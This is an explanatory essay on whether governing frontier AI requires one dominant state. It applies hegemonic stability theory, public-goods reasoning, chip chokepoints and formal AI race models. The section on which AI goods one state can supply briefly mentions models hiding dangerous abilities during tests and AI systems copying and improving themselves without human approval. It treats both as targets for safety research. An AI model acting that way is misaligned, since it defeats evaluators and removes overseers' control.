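# Does governing frontier AI require one leading state with a veto?

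## The question and the terms it uses

Frontier AI governance is the body of laws, international agreements and company practices that determine who may build and release the most capable AI models, and who may buy the specialised chips that run them. Much of this governance consists of refusing a release or a sale. For example, a developer's own testers may judge a finished model too dangerous to release, or officials may suspect that a foreign data-centre company ordering fifty thousand chips from their country is buying them for an army. The question is who can refuse in such cases, and whether a refusal works only if one state is strong enough to stop every other developer from releasing a similar model and every other seller from filling the order.

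Hegemonic stability theory, which grew out of the study of the world economy, gives a reason to think that governing frontier AI requires one leading state with a veto. It holds that open and stable international rules depend on a single dominant state that pays for them and enforces them. The economist Charles Kindleberger, whose work started the theory, thought that a stable world economy needed "one stabilizer" (quoted in Cohen 2008, *A Really Big Question*). But trade and money are very different from AI chips, and whether the claim also holds for AI depends partly on what its terms mean.

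### Hegemons, regimes and public goods

A hegemon is a state with enough power over an issue to make and enforce rules, and the will to do so. The political scientist Keohane (2016), in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, described hegemony as the ability to make and enforce the rules. The definition here also includes will because a state may choose not to use its power. Chatham House, the London policy institute, regards the United States and China as the dominant powers in AI, and argues that the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, has no incentive to constrain its AI industry. If that is right, at least one of the two states that might act as hegemon lacks the will. The definition refers to power over an issue because a state can dominate the supply of chips and have little say over data.

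An international regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures that states accept in one area, with or without a treaty. These four parts come from the standard definition, in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982). In an imaginary regime for AI models, the principle could be a shared belief that a model able to help design a pathogen endangers every country. The norm could be that each state is responsible for what developers on its territory release. A rule would make that obligation specific, for example by banning release without outside tests, and a decision procedure would set who votes on what the tests contain.

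The division helps classify changes to a regime. If the members replace one test with another, Krasner would call it a change within the regime. If they drop the obligation itself, the regime has ended or been replaced. If every document stays in force while developers quietly skip the tests, the regime has weakened. Krasner's own example is diplomacy. Spies who pose as diplomats weaken the regime that protects envoys, but their secrecy shows that they do not dispute its principles. When groups with the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats, they challenged the regime itself. Krasner admits that such judgements are never easy, because the same behaviour can mean different things depending on what the parties intend and accept.

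Krasner also distinguishes regimes from one-off agreements and from restraint based only on short-term calculation. During the Korean War, both sides observed limits such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Krasner cites, would not call those limits a regime, because they shifted whenever interests and power shifted. Nor would it be a regime if two rival governments each held back a model for one spring because they feared what the other would do. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane uses a slightly looser definition, in which a norm is any standard of behaviour framed as rights and obligations, whether or not states adopt it for selfish reasons. His definition suits AI better, since a government that accepts limits on its own developers will very probably do so out of self-interest.

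The last of these terms, public good, comes from economics. It means a benefit that nobody can withhold from others and that one person's use does not reduce for the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for it, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting, so Sally has little reason to contribute. If everyone reasons this way, nobody pays for the light. Hegemonic stability theory treats stable rules as a public good and the hegemon as a state rich enough to pay for them alone. In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) points out that the theory has a benevolent version, in which the leader bears the cost, and a coercive one, in which it makes others share it. Both assume that the issue is a public good and that states cannot organise collectively to supply it. If either assumption is false,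 the theory no longer supports the case for a hegemon.

AI does not fit into a single category of good. A chip is an ordinary private good, because the seller can refuse a buyer and two buyers cannot both own it. A model offered over the internet is closer to what CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* calls a club good, which many people can use at once but from which the owner can exclude people. The fit is loose, because every query takes some computing power. A model whose files anyone can download behaves like a public good, as the streetlight does. Safety from an AI catastrophe also looks like a public good, though *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an open question whether and how that label helps. The thing being controlled can therefore be a different kind of good from the benefit of controlling it. A government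 can withhold a chip from one buyer, but it cannot withhold from one country the safety that follows when nobody builds a dangerous model. Control over chips gives that government a means of enforcement, but every other state is tempted to leave the enforcing to someone else because it would share in the safety anyway.

### Two kinds of veto

A veto over activity is the power to stop a particular chip sale, training run or model release. A veto over rules is the power to stop a body from adopting, changing or enforcing a rule. Using the same word for both is unfortunate because the two powers can have opposite effects.

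A veto can block an activity or a change to the rules. Suppose twenty states set up an agency that must approve every model above a certain size before release. When the agency refuses to approve a model, it uses a veto over activity, which slows AI down. A year later, smaller models have become just as dangerous, and the agency's staff propose lowering the size limit. The charter requires unanimity, and the state where most of the developers have their headquarters votes no, so the smaller models are released without approval. That state has used a veto over rules, in this case to block a restriction on AI. A veto over rules protects whatever rule is already in place, so if the twenty states had started with a ban on large models, the same state could have kept the ban by voting against lifting it.

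Most proposals combine vetoes over activity with vetoes over rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that national regulators require approval before developers proceed and again before release. An international agency would harmonise and monitor those national systems, and a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips would support them. The required approvals are vetoes over activity. Someone must also decide when approval is required and which chips count as advanced, and whoever can block that decision holds a veto over rules.

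Having a veto, whether through voting rules or control of a supply, is different from being dominant. In a body that requires unanimity, the weakest member can block a rule as firmly as the strongest. A state that hosts the only maker of an essential machine can stop a sale without belonging to any international body. A dominant state might also get its way without a formal veto, so even proof that AI rules need a dominant state would not settle whether the voting rules should favour it.

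### Chips, models and data

The three technical inputs to an AI system are data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is the easiest to govern because large clusters of chips can be detected, their capacity can be measured, sellers can refuse buyers, and a few suppliers dominate several steps of chip production.

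Typically, one company designs an AI chip and another prints the design onto silicon in a fabrication plant, using lithography machines, which draw the circuits with light (extreme ultraviolet light for the most advanced chips). According to *The Compute Hierarchy*, by the research centre TRENDS, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the most sophisticated chips, on machines that a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds. The finished chips go into data centres that hold tens of thousands of them and use large amounts of electricity and water. A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can cut others off. Export controls, by which a government forbids or licenses sales abroad, work best at chokepoints. Because TSMC is in Taiwan and ASML is in the Netherlands, no single state has the whole chain on its own soil. A would-be hegemon over chips therefore needs other governments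 to cooperate, willingly or under pressure.

Control over compute also has limits. Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms and hardware can weaken it, that some narrow models are dangerous without needing much compute, and that controls give buyers reasons to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Its developer first trains it, which takes more compute than any other part of development, then refines it and deploys it, or puts it to use, often in many copies at once. A company can deploy a model internally, so a ban on public release does not by itself prevent the model's use. A developer that offers remote access runs the model on machines it controls, so it can refuse a user or end access for everyone. It can instead publish the trained parameters, the numbers that make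 up the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. A veto over publishing the parameters therefore has to come before publication to have much effect, while a veto over remote access can come after access has begun.

The term "data" covers two separate matters. One is training data, the text, images and other material from which a model learns, much of it from the public internet. The other is the movement of data across borders, which is subject to rules on, for example, whether a company may send records about one country's residents to servers in another. Data and trained models are both easy to copy, and Sastry and colleagues consider access to either much harder to restrict than access to chips. A state that can police chips may be unable to police data or models by the same means.

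### Versions of the claim

"AI rules need a dominant state" can mean that such a state is necessary (no regime exists without one), that it is sufficient (a regime follows wherever there is one), or only that it helps. Writers on the theory have not all meant the same thing. According to *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, the original formulations treat a powerful state's supply of public goods as a necessary condition. In his own summary of the theory, which Cohen quotes, Keohane makes the milder claim that dominance helps, calling power structures with one country on top "most conducive" to strong regimes.

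Each version can be about creating a regime or about maintaining one. Keohane argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, because states can keep a regime going under conditions in which they could not have founded it. A hegemon might therefore be needed only to create the regime. The evidence that would count against each version depends on which stage it is about.

| Version | Evidence against it for creating a regime | Evidence against it for keeping one |
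|---|---|---|
| A dominant state is necessary | States without a hegemon among them found a regime and obey it | The hegemon declines or leaves, and the other states go on obeying |
| A dominant state is sufficient | A state with the power and the will proposes rules, and the others reject or ignore them | The hegemon keeps paying and enforcing, and compliance collapses anyway |
| A dominant state helps | Across comparable attempts, regimes form as often without a hegemon as with one | Across comparable regimes, those without a hegemon last as long and bind as tightly |

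Treating chips, models and data as separate areas gives eighteen claims, some of which can be true while others are false. Showing that one state is indispensable to chip controls, for example, doesn't establish anything about data. The broadest claim, that one state must dominate all three areas, is false if a regime without a hegemon holds in any of them.

These tests are harder to apply than they look in the table. The sufficient version is nearly true by definition. If a hegemon is a state that can and will enforce rules, then whenever rules fail, a defender of the claim can reply that the state lacked the power or the will. Measuring power and will before the outcome is known avoids this problem. One sign of power would be control of a chokepoint, and a sign of will would be sales that a government has made its own companies give up.

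The claim that a hegemon is necessary is the easiest version to refute, because one clear counterexample is enough, but the example has to involve real cooperation. Keohane distinguishes cooperation, in which governments adjust their policies to one another, from harmony, in which each government does what it already wanted to do and the results happen to suit the others. If two governments refuse to supply the same buyer, each for its own reasons, neither has adjusted its policy to the other, so the case does not show that states can cooperate without a hegemon.

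Failures are also ambiguous. If no AI regime forms and there is no hegemon, that fits the theory, but it also fits other accounts. Krasner holds that regimes cannot matter where states care only about doing better than their rivals. Rivalry would then be the obstacle, whoever leads. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* cites differences in ideology, economic system and style of government as further difficulties.

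### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theoretical argument can show what the claim assumes, as Snidal's does, but not whether governments dealing with AI meet those assumptions. Formal models, in which an author writes down each player's options and payoffs and works out what the players will do, are more logically rigorous. A single consistent model in which equals cooperate disproves the idea that cooperation without a leader is impossible in principle, but it doesn't show whether real payoffs resemble those in the model.

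Statistical tests suit the version on which dominance merely helps, because they compare many cases. But there have been few hegemons to compare. In Cohen's account, the pattern behind the theory consists of a British period, an American period and a gap between the wars when nobody led, and no statistical technique can make up for so small a sample. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because a researcher can create many groups and give a leader to some of them at random, which makes the cause of any difference in the results clear. However, the participants are usually people playing for small sums, who don't face the pressures that voters, generals and companies put on a ministry. Simulation games, in which players take the parts of governments or AI companies, restore some of those pressures, but they are run only a few times and their results depend on who takes part.

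Historical cases involve real states with real stakes, and they can show whether the hegemon acted before the regime formed or joined afterwards. They are hard to compare with AI, however, because a model is a file rather than a heavy, traceable material like uranium. Studying how governments and companies controlled AI in 2025 and 2026 avoids that problem and shows who stopped a sale or a release. But two years is too short a time to distinguish a regime from an arrangement that will last only as long as the present balance of interests. Analysis of voting rules gives the most exact answers, because anyone can calculate who is able to block a decision from the members' votes and the required majority. It cannot show whether a government that loses such a vote would obey.

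## The theoretical case for and against a dominant state

Hegemonic stability theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression 1929–1939* (1973), Kindleberger asked why the slump spread so far and lasted so long. He thought a world economy in trouble needs a country that keeps buying foreign goods when prices collapse, keeps lending abroad when others stop, and lends to banks in a panic. Britain had done these jobs before the First World War but could no longer afford them. The United States had the money but was unwilling to do them, and in 1930 it raised its tariffs instead. Other governments protected their own economies in turn, and the slump got worse for everyone.

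In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups supply too little of a public good because each member hopes that others will provide it. He made an exception for what he called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains so much from the good that it would provide it alone. A world with a hegemon is a privileged group. Blomquist and colleagues apply this idea to AI, arguing that a great power might set and enforce safety standards for its own purposes and the rest of the world would benefit too. They add that several great powers acting separately may provoke one another into racing, which would undo some of the benefit.

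In 1976, in one of the founding texts of the theory, Stephen Krasner reached a similar conclusion by considering what states want from trade. A hegemon prefers open markets because they raise its income and because it can do without any one trading partner more easily than the partner can do without it. That imbalance also gives it the means to push other states to open their markets. According to *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories* (Ndzendze and Marwala 2023), Krasner considered force an inefficient way to change other countries' economic policies and likely to provoke resistance from middle-sized powers. A hegemon is not strictly necessary for open trade in his account, because he also expected trade to be open in a world of many small states, none of which could prosper behind closed borders.

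In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin added an account of how hegemony begins and ends. The winner of a major war writes the rules and supplies some public goods, such as security and a stable currency, which give other states a reason to accept its position. But the cost of maintaining its dominance rises, rivals adopt its technology, and one eventually becomes strong enough to challenge it. Keohane named the theory in a 1980 article, where he found that it only partly explained changes in the rules governing oil, trade and money.

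### Leaders who pay and leaders who charge

Suppose that four states would benefit from a shared institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The institute costs 10 and yields benefits worth 30, of which one large state receives 15 and three small states receive 5 each. No state can be prevented from using the findings. The large state builds the institute alone, because its benefit of 15 is more than the cost of 10, and the small states benefit without paying.

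This is the benevolent version of the theory, although the leader doesn't have to be kind, because it is better off paying for the institute than going without it. In the coercive version, the leader builds the institute and charges the small states for it.

| Charge to each small state | Leader's net gain | Each small state's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 23 | −1 |

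Up to a charge of 5, no small state is worse off than it would be without the institute. Above 5, the small states would rather have no institute, and the leader is just collecting tribute. Both situations are "hegemonic stability" in the sense that the rules hold and one state backs them, so stability alone does little to show whether the other states benefit.

The benevolent version also needs a leader that receives a large share of the benefit, while the coercive version needs one that can force other states to contribute. A state that received only 7.5 of the 30 would never build the institute alone, but it would if it could extract a little more than 2.5 from the others. The table leaves out the drawbacks of forcing states to contribute. Ndzendze and Marwala cite Keohane's point that a hegemon cannot easily use military force for economic ends, because it may lose the same countries'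 cooperation on other matters it cares about.

### When a few states can replace the leader

Now suppose that the four states are equal and receive 7.5 each. None builds the institute alone, since 7.5 is less than the cost of 10. But any two receive 15 together, so if they split the cost, each gains 2.5, even though the other two pay nothing. Snidal called the smallest set of states that can do this a k-group, and here k is 2. A hegemon is the case in which k is 1, which is why Snidal called hegemonic stability "only a special case of international cooperation".

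Members of the k-group have no reason to give in to the usual temptation to let others pay, because the institute needs both payers. If one quits, the other will not spend 10 to get 7.5, so the institute closes and the quitter loses its own gain of 2.5. This is the main objection to the claim that a dominant state is necessary, and it succeeds as a matter of logic.

Someone still has to decide which two states pay. Each state would rather get 7.5 without paying than pay and end up with 2.5, so all four may wait for the others, and the institute may open late or never. When one state is far larger than the rest, everyone knows who will pay. This is an advantage of having a leader, but it doesn't show that a leader is necessary.

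The objection also depends on a few states holding most of the power. With a hundred equal states, each would receive 0.3, and the institute would need 34 contributors, each hoping that another state would take its place. Snidal's argument is therefore encouraging for a world with two, three or four strong AI powers, but much less so for one where dozens of states matter equally.

Snidal went further and argued that a hegemon's decline can leave the world better off. To see how this might happen, suppose that the institute in the example could add a second laboratory, which would cost another 8 and yield another 14 in total. A leader that receives half of every benefit would get 7 from the laboratory and would refuse to pay 8 for it. If power later evened out among the four states, any three of them would get 10.5 together and would gain by paying. The leader could have asked the small states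 to cover the difference, so the result depends on their having lost the habit of contributing while someone else was paying. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but they judged Snidal's defence of the point ill-founded and built a different model to support it.

A k-group of great powers may still need rules of its own. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, on who manages international economic crises, proposes that a few powerful countries can act as a "group hegemon". According to the paper, they need both enough combined power and an institution that shapes how they behave towards one another.

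In AI, the obvious k-group is the United States and China. Chatham House (2026) is pessimistic about it because geopolitical rivals cannot trust each other to respect limits on military capabilities. The institute example avoids this problem by assuming that neither payer minds the other also receiving 7.5. If each government cares only about being ahead of the other, a benefit that both receive equally is worth nothing to either, so neither will pay for it. But a state seeking hegemony would face the same rival, and it would not be a hegemon if that rival could refuse its rules.

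Chatham House also thinks that rapid progress may become politically feasible only when the harm from inaction is too great. In the example, a frightening accident would raise the value governments put on the institute. If the total value rose from 30 to 60, each of the four equal states would receive 15, and any one of them would build it alone. The number of states a project needs therefore depends partly on how dangerous governments believe AI to be, and it can change even if their relative power stays the same.

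### Repeated dealings and exclusion

Keohane's own objection, in *After Hegemony* (1984), is that states deal with one another repeatedly. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) explains that in a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. If they meet only once and nobody enforces cooperation, both cheat and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Over many years of dealings, a state that cheats can lose more than it gains.

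Suppose the four equal states split the cost of the institute, so that each pays 2.5 and gains 5 every year. If one stops paying and the others cover its share, it gains 7.5 that year. If the others then close the institute, it gains nothing in later years. Cheating is worthwhile only if the state values each year's benefit at less than a third of the previous year's, which would be very impatient. But if the state can hide the missing money for five years while the institute's reserves cover the gap, cheating is worthwhile for any state that values each year's benefit at less than about 80% of the previous year's. A government facing an election could well be that impatient.

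Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, started from the premise that if conflict is the rule in world politics, lasting patterns of cooperation need an explanation. He argued there and in *After Hegemony* that governments want regimes whether or not a hegemon exists, because regimes give them information about who is keeping their promises and make each new agreement easier to reach.

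However, the threat to close the institute may be empty. The three remaining states would pay about 3.3 each and still gain more than 4, so they would probably keep it open and let the cheat benefit. Repeated dealings also will not restrain a government that expects the first very capable AI system to bring a permanent lead, because it has no later rounds to worry about. Finally, someone has to do the monitoring. Every member benefits from it, so it is itself a public good that a leader might end up paying for.

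The threat against a state that cheats becomes much more credible if the others can exclude it from the benefits. Suppose the institute issues safety certificates only to states that pay. Each of the four equal states then chooses between paying 2.5 for a benefit of 7.5 and paying nothing but getting no benefit. All four pay, so the institute needs neither a leader nor a k-group.

John Conybeare made a similar argument against the theory in 1984. Free trade, he argued, is not a public good, because a country can lower its tariffs for one partner and keep them for another. A very large importer can even gain from tariffs, because they can push world prices down, so a dominant state may have reason to exploit the system it supposedly maintains. Joanne Gowa partly defended the theory in a 1989 article, although writers often list her alongside Conybeare as a critic. She argued that critics overstate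 their objections to the theory's premises about free trade, public goods and privileged groups. In her view, those premises still capture real barriers to free trade, such as the way each state's best policy depends on what the others do.

How much this helps with AI depends on what the members want from the regime. A group can reserve certificates, testing tools and market access for its members, but it can't reserve safety from a catastrophe, as the first section explained. A state that has no use for the certificates can enjoy that safety without joining.

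### Institutions that outlast their founder, and offers that leave no choice

In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry accepts that a dominant state is well placed to found institutions but argues that they can outlast its dominance. A state at the height of its power has reason to bind itself with rules, because weaker states will then accept its order without fearing that they could lose everything. Once they have built their laws and businesses around the rules, replacing the rules is harder than keeping them. The same could happen in the institute example. If the large state leaves, the three small ones still receive 15 together, enough to pay the 10. They had no reason to organise while the leader was paying, but they may manage it if the institute has already brought them together.

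AI institutions are too young to have built this kind of loyalty, which takes decades, so a change of government can undo them quickly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that countries can hardly sustain cooperation on global problems if new governments drop the safety standards their predecessors agreed to. If anything, this is a reason not to rely on a single leader, since an institute funded by one state is in danger whenever that state holds an election. With four funders, it could lose one and still have enough money.

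Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) argues that states can join a regime voluntarily and still be worse off than before it existed. He attributes this to "go-it-alone power", the ability of some states to start an arrangement without the rest and thereby remove the situation that the rest preferred. Suppose a country earns 6 a year from selling untested AI services in two large markets. The two governments then agree to admit only services with a safety certificate. The country can now earn 0 outside the arrangement, or 4 inside it after paying for the tests. It joins without being threatened, but earns 2 less a year than before the agreement.

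*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) recommends something close to this. Democracies would form a coalition, make access to their markets conditional on verifiable safety standards, and stop uncertified AI agents at a "digital border". The plan relies on purchasing power because, according to the paper, better algorithms will probably weaken controls on chips, a risk that Sastry and colleagues also raise. It would fail against a country with another large market to sell to. Where it worked, a group of states would exercise a kind of coercion without needing one dominant state. Gruber's argument therefore does not show that a hegemon is necessary, though it does cast doubt on treating a long list of signatories as evidence that a regime is good for all of them.

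### Which AI goods one state can supply

Whether a leader is needed also depends on whose efforts determine the outcome. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts global public goods on this basis. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort, since one country's success protects everyone. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because the disease survives if one country fails to stop it. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of what all countries do. Parts of AI governance resemble each of these types, and Blomquist and colleagues apply the same division to AI safety.

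Evaluation methods come close to a best-shot good. If one laboratory discovers a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability during a test, anyone who has the method can use it, and nobody needs to discover it again. A dominant state could pay for all of the research without any other government's agreement. But so could a middle-sized state or a company, because the discovery depends on skill and access to advanced models rather than on power over other countries. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that advanced countries outside the main rivalries could take on such work as "safety entrepreneurs", though they concede that the states with the most advanced AI are currently rivals.

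A leader that has the method must also be willing to share it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that a technological leader may share safety work unilaterally when doing so serves its interests. For example, it might give away a technique that stops AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval, provided the technique reduces global risk and reveals nothing of commercial or military value. That condition is demanding. Blomquist and colleagues think testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms can be separated from work that makes models more capable. Research on aligning advanced models (getting them to do what their developers intend) and on supervising them at scale is much harder to separate, so a state that shares it may be helping a competitor.

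A published safety method protects nobody if developers don't use it, and the best-shot logic doesn't apply to adoption. Suppose that five states each have developers who could train a model dangerous to the whole world, and four of the states, including the largest, forbid it. The danger then depends on the fifth state, and stricter rules in the largest won't change what the fifth state's developers do. A dominant state can restrain its own companies without help, but it needs consent or coercion to restrain developers elsewhere.

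Restraint in AI is a weakest-link good, like disease eradication, because the result depends on the country that does least, but the incentives differ. Countries where smallpox lingered usually wanted to be rid of it and lacked the money or clinics, so richer countries could solve the problem by paying. By contrast, a country that keeps developing a dangerous model may have all the money it needs, and may gain most from continuing when everyone else has stopped. Barrett covers "mutual restraint" in a separate chapter from weakest-link goods, and AI fits better there. Money can still help, since some governments would like to supervise AI but lack the staff. Blomquist and colleagues recommend basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where AI is developed or deployed, which a rich leader could finance.

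A leader can easily coerce a small state that depends on its chips and customers, but would find it very hard to coerce a rival of similar size. If the leader is itself the least careful state, coercion doesn't help, because no other state is strong enough to correct it. The number of possible weak links will probably also grow. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that improving algorithms will lower the threshold for dangerous capability, and notes that open-weight models have already spread a good deal of harmful potential. A leader would then have to win over or police more and more places, while its control of hardware would help less and less.

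Some tasks fall between best-shot and weakest-link problems because they depend on the combined effort of many countries. Blomquist and colleagues think common assessment standards are one such task, as was protecting the ozone layer, which required both producers and consumers of the gases that damage it to cut back. A dominant state can contribute more than any other and still not do enough, since developers can move to places with lighter rules.

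Access to chips is a private good, so supplying it requires no public spirit. Denying access is harder, and whether one state can do it alone depends on whether suppliers can replace one another. A country that holds a chokepoint can stop the chips by itself, so even a dominant state may need its consent. Political scientists call the use of chokepoints for pressure "weaponized interdependence". Where firms in two countries sell the same thing, both governments have to refuse, which makes denial a weakest-link good that fails if either allows sales.

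A state that controls chips can withhold them, so it could also offer them as a reward to countries that accept outside tests of their models. Safety itself cannot serve as the reward, because no country can be excluded from it. Offering chips is the most plausible theoretical way for a state to use its dominance in hardware to secure rules for models. But it works only on countries that need the chips, and a group of suppliers acting together could do it just as well as a single dominant state.

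### Direct applications of the theory to AI

In their book's chapter on hegemonic stability theory and AI, Ndzendze and Marwala restate the theory as a prediction that if the state with the most advanced military AI keeps or increases its relative economic size, conflict becomes less likely in its neighbourhood and its spheres of influence. This prediction is about war, so even if it is true, it does not tell us whether states can agree on rules for AI without a hegemon. Ndzendze and Marwala do not test the prediction, and their graphs, which show war breaking out when the gap in military spending narrows, plot hypothetical numbers. They also describe an earlier model, by Marwala and a co-author, in which two states that know they are equally militarised are less likely to fight. This result is in tension with the theory, which treats equality as dangerous.

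Ndzendze and Marwala expect the states that develop AI first to set its standards and ethics, and they point to the Pentagon's five principles for military AI, published in 2020, and to China's 2017 plan to lead in AI laws and regulations. This is evidence that powerful states try to write the rules, but two powers drafting separate sets of rules do not amount to a hegemon with a regime. They also note that governments may not be the main players. Google, Apple, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon together spent $54 billion on research and development, by a 2019 count they cite, while the US Defense Department planned about $4 billion for AI research in fiscal 2020. Both figures are old and they don't measure quite the same thing, but the problem is real, because a state whose companies own the technology is a hegemon only if it can make those companies obey.

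Another group of writers starts from what Joseph Nye called the "Kindleberger trap", the danger that an old leader stops supplying public goods before a new one is ready to supply them. Brookings' *Global economic governance* (2026) describes today's world economy in these terms, as a mix of major-power conflict and a leadership vacuum. Few works apply the idea to AI, and those that do are slight. *Hegemonic Stability Theory*, on the unsigned website You On AI Field Guide, asks whether any power is providing, or could provide, the governance that the transition to advanced AI needs.

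The Kindleberger trap does not show that a dominant state is necessary. The 1930s fit Kindleberger's account of a missing hegemon, but they fit Snidal's logic equally well. Britain and the United States could have shared the cost of stabilising the world economy, as two of the four equal states share the cost of the institute, but they failed to agree. We cannot tell from the collapse alone whether the world economy needed a new leader or a better bargain between two strong states.

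Advocates of American leadership tend to make a more modest claim. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, argue that the United States should lead global AI governance without monopolising it. They draw on nuclear governance, which they think worked because it combined American strategic leadership with a legitimate international institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency. They stress the agency's independence. In 2003 its director told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, which contradicted the American case for war.

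Their own account is evidence against the idea that dominance is sufficient. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed international limits on the technology, and the Soviet Union blocked them. It is harder to judge from their case whether dominance is necessary, because leadership and a legitimate institution were both present and one example cannot separate their effects. They also describe a powerful state holding a regime back. The Trump administration demanded a clause that kept the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had proposed, from developing high-level norms or policy. For at least the partnership's first three years, its steering committee read the clause so broadly that the partnership's experts could not study governance at all.

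The opposite claim, that no country can lead alone, has a similar gap. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2026) criticises export controls and "technological blockades" for putting national security above the common good, and argues that cooperation is the most rational choice because no country can address global challenges alone. Even if that is true, it shows only that one country is not enough. A regime might need many members and still need one of them to be dominant.

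Turbov (2026) questions whether the contest has a single leader. He writes that Washington measures leadership in AI by computing scale, market value and the performance of frontier models, while Beijing measures it by how widely and deeply a country uses AI. A state could be first by one of these measures and second by the other. Turbov sees governance emerging from many separate forums rather than from a single leader, and Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* likewise favors expanding that distributed system over consolidating it. Neither position refutes the theory, since a spread of forums may produce weak rules. But none of the writers who apply the theory to AI rules out a small group of states doing the hegemon's job, so they have shown at most that a leader would help.

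## Formal models of AI rivalry with one leader, two or many

Every state in the previous section's example wants the shared institute to exist, whoever builds it. In a race, however, each side wants to finish first, and rushing endangers everyone. Much of the later work on such races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins.

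The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI works safely, so a winner with a care level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. To a losing team, a rival's safe win is worth 1 minus a number called enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

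### How much care a lead buys

If the leader is 0.4 more capable than the runner-up, enmity is 0.5 and everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its care at 0.8, the highest level that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake. The risk of disaster is then 20%. The runner-up could win only by cutting its own care to just under 0.4, and winning that way is worth about 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.4, because it gives the runner-up an 80% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. If the leader set its care at 0.9, the runner-up could win with care of almost 0.5 and would do better by overtaking.

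In general, the leader's care equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead in the example fell to 0.2, the risk would rise to 60%, while a lead of 0.5 would let the leader take complete care. This relationship is the clearest formal argument for a dominant state. But halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, so two rivals who come to fear each other less can get the same safety without either pulling ahead.

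Extra teams usually make things worse because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader in capability. The table shows the formulas' results when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Risk of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
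| 10 | 90% | 91% |

The zeros in the first row follow from the model's assumption that only haste causes disaster, since a team without rivals has no reason to hurry. The model doesn't cover a monopolist that misjudges the danger or doesn't care about it.

Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats four others. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. In most other cases fewer teams are better, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. Several states could merge their efforts in a joint project without one dominating the rest.

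### When a lead makes the race more dangerous

In Armstrong's model the better score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states, so a better score raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. A race is more "decisive" the more a small advantage raises that chance. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because taking slightly less care gives a state a much better chance of winning.

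Luck also changes the effect of information. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when the race is highly decisive. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. A dominant state can therefore benefit from a lead that everyone can see. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem of a hidden lead with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force built quickly because it believed it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

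In some formal models of AI races, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Both states then take less care, since each one's caution removes only part of the danger. A leader's restraint is worth less in such a race, even if its lead is secure.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study when a state deploys a technology before it has learned to make it safe. They find that a laggard takes this risk if the rivals are highly hostile and it is not too far behind. A simplified calculation illustrates this, using the payoffs from Armstrong's model and assuming that the leader is certain to win safely if the laggard waits. Suppose that a laggard that deploys now has a 40% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and that otherwise the leader still wins. Deploying is then its better option if enmity exceeds one third. For a much weaker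 laggard, with a 5% chance of winning and the same 20% chance of disaster, enmity must exceed 0.8.

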